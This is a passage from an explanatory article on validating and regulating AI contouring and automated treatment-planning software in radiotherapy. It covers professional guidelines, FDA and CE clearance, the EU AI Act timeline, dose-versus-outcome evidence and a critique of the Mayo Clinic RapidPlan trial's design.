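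Treatment techniques also change. *Can knowledge-based autoplanning keep up with advances in radiotherapy optimization* tested an existing knowledge-based model on RapidArc Dynamic, a newer form of VMAT with more freedom in how the beam moves. In 48 patients, the old model's plans for the new technique were at least as good as ordinary VMAT plans, so switching was safe. But a model trained on plans for the new technique spared every organ better except the parotids, which showed that the old model left much of the technique's capability unused. A re-test that only checked whether plans met the constraints could easily have missed this.

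Automatic monitoring can stop working without anyone noticing, so the IAEA advises testing it with data that should trigger an alarm.

### What the guidance leaves open

Professional bodies agree on most of this, but they do not give clinics a pass mark. The Royal College reports no consensus on which geometric scores are good enough for clinical use. The IAEA considers it difficult to set clear criteria for the size of a commissioning test, though the arithmetic above shows what a test of a given size can prove.

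The college's guidance also covers only contouring. *A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (2024) covers more, including treatment planning, delivery checks and model updates. (AAPM is the American Association of Physicists in Medicine.) Its contributors agreed on the topics through a Delphi process, in which experts answer in rounds until their views settle. They produced 19 statements graded "recommended" or "highly recommended". The review *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy* highlights the guideline's emphasis on transparency, standard reporting and making models available for others to check.

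Hospitals cannot judge whether a tool suits their patients if the vendor won't disclose what data it was trained on. *AID-RT*, which grew out of a 2023 ESTRO workshop, provides a standard form for documenting a radiotherapy model, its training data and its evaluation. A clinic could reasonably refuse to buy a tool if the vendor won't fill in the form.

### What clearance establishes

Contouring and planning programs are medical devices, so their makers need a regulator's permission or a formal assessment before selling them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most such software after the maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. Clearance does not normally require a trial showing that patients do better. The European Union uses CE marking, and Britain accepts a CE mark or its own UKCA mark.

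In September 2023, NICE allowed British hospitals to use nine CE-marked contouring products while researchers gathered more evidence, provided that a healthcare professional reviewed every contour. Britain's radiation regulations still place responsibility on the people who approve the contours. Open-source programs usually have no CE mark, so a hospital that wants to use one clinically must meet the regulatory requirements itself.

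Regulators clear a product for a stated use. Baroudi and colleagues point out that American providers may be legally responsible if they harm a patient by using a device in a way the FDA has not approved. A hospital that retrains a product on its own plans should also check whether the approval still covers the changed version. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, makers can get advance agreement for specified updates to AI software and then make those updates without a new application. This is sensible for the regulator, but it means a cleared product may change after a hospital has tested it.

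The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date probably applies to radiotherapy software, because the Act separately treats AI in products that have their own safety laws. The medical device rules still apply in the meantime, and hospitals have no reason to delay their own logging.

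Clearance means that a regulator or assessor has accepted the maker's evidence for a particular use. This rules out some poor products and gives the hospital someone to hold to account. It does not establish that the contours follow the hospital's protocol, that a particular share of plans will be usable without changes, or that staff will notice the bad ones. MD Anderson, for example, found that a commercial network mislabelled the gel spacers in its prostate patients, and the hospital could not have learned from a certificate that it needed to check for this.

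### Whether good doses are enough

None of the tests so far measures patient outcomes. The best argument for leaving outcomes out is that a salivary gland, for example, responds to the radiation it receives, regardless of who or what planned the dose. If an automated plan delivers the same dose as a good manual plan, the outcomes should be the same, and a trial comparing the two would take years to confirm that.

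Such a trial would also need about 1,470 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of troublesome dry mouth from 40% to 35%. The software would probably change several times before the trial finished.

This argument works if the doses are the same everywhere in the body. Dose criteria cover only some measures in some structures, so a plan can do well on all of them and still differ in dose somewhere that matters. Thi, Luca and colleagues (2026), in *Dysphagia optimized knowledge‐based planning for head and neck cancer*, describe an existing planning model that treated the pharynx as a single organ. They added 36 patients whose swallowing muscles were contoured individually. If a model limits only the average dose to the whole pharynx, its plans can meet that limit and still give one of those muscles a high dose.

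Trials of proton treatment provide a more direct test, since protons usually spare more healthy tissue. OncLive reports that in an American randomised trial, protons weakened the immune system 15% less than X-ray treatment did. Checking plans against the usual constraints for the spinal cord, parotids and other organs would not have revealed this effect on immune cells.

In TORPEdO, the British trial, the comparison between protons and X-rays depended on the outcome measured. ASTRO (2025), the American Society for Radiation Oncology, reported no meaningful difference in patient-reported swallowing or quality of life after a year. Targeted Oncology's *Proton Therapy Cuts Feeding Tube Dependence in Throat Cancer* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 0.23 in favour of protons for a combined measure of tube feeding or severe weight loss among 178 patients. A fall from 25% to 7%, the difference the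 trial was designed to detect, would give about the same ratio. The article's title mentions only feeding tubes, but ASTRO had reported no meaningful difference in tube dependence, so a reduction in severe weight loss may account for much of the benefit.

These trials show that a better dose can help patients in one respect and make no visible difference in another. They do not show that automated planning has hidden effects, because protons differ from X-rays far more than two X-ray plans differ from each other. Dose criteria, with careful review of the targets, are a reasonable basis for introducing a tool that closely reproduces a clinic's existing plans. But a 2 Gy drop in average dose is weak evidence that patients will swallow better. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a 2026 review, recommends tracking side effects and treatment delays as well as plan edits after a tool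 goes live. This costs much less than a trial and could reveal a large problem.

#### The Mayo Clinic trial

The Mayo Clinic says its randomised trial of RapidPlan is meant to measure the "magnitude of clinical benefit", which assumes that a benefit exists. According to a copy of the registry record on Syfrah (2023), the trial enrolled 204 people at six Mayo sites and finished on 29 October 2025. The record, last updated in January 2026, contains no results, and none appear to have been published by early December 2026.

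The main outcome is the change in a swallowing score, which runs from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). The score comes from a questionnaire that patients complete before treatment, at the end of treatment and three months later. Secondary outcomes include physician-reported side effects, plan quality and planning time.

The trial tests software as an aid to a human planner. In both groups, people drew the targets and organs, and a dosimetrist made a plan. In the assisted group, the dosimetrist then ran that plan through RapidPlan, received a list of possible improvements and amended the plan before the physician approved it. A good result would support that use, but it would provide little evidence about plans that a computer makes from start to finish and none about automated contours.

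How the trial assigned patients also complicates the comparison. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the trial placed three patients in the standard group for every one in the assisted group during the first third of enrolment, to give dosimetrists time to learn the new workflow. The ratio was one to one in the middle third and one to three in the last. If these ratios held exactly, the numbers of patients were as follows.

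| Stage of enrolment | Standard planning | Software-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 51 | 17 |
| Middle third | 34 | 34 |
| Last third | 17 | 51 |

So half the assisted patients joined in the last third, compared with one in six of the others. If swallowing scores improved by 3 points from each third to the next for an unrelated reason, such as better nursing, the assisted group would look 2 points better overall even if the software did nothing. Comparing patients within each third would remove this bias.

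A different bias could hide a real benefit, because dosimetrists who see RapidPlan's suggestions may learn from them and make better plans for the standard group too. The investigators anticipated this and plan a second analysis that accounts for when each patient joined, but no analysis can fully recover a difference between the groups that this learning has removed.

The Mayo trial is also small for the effect the software is likely to have. If swallowing scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 100 patients per group give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Stanford's automated plans lowered the average dose to the pharynx by only 1 Gy, which would be unlikely to change swallowing scores by 10 points. If the trial finds no difference, the software's advice could still have helped a little. If it finds a large difference, researchers should check whether the assisted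 patients' doses fell enough to explain it.
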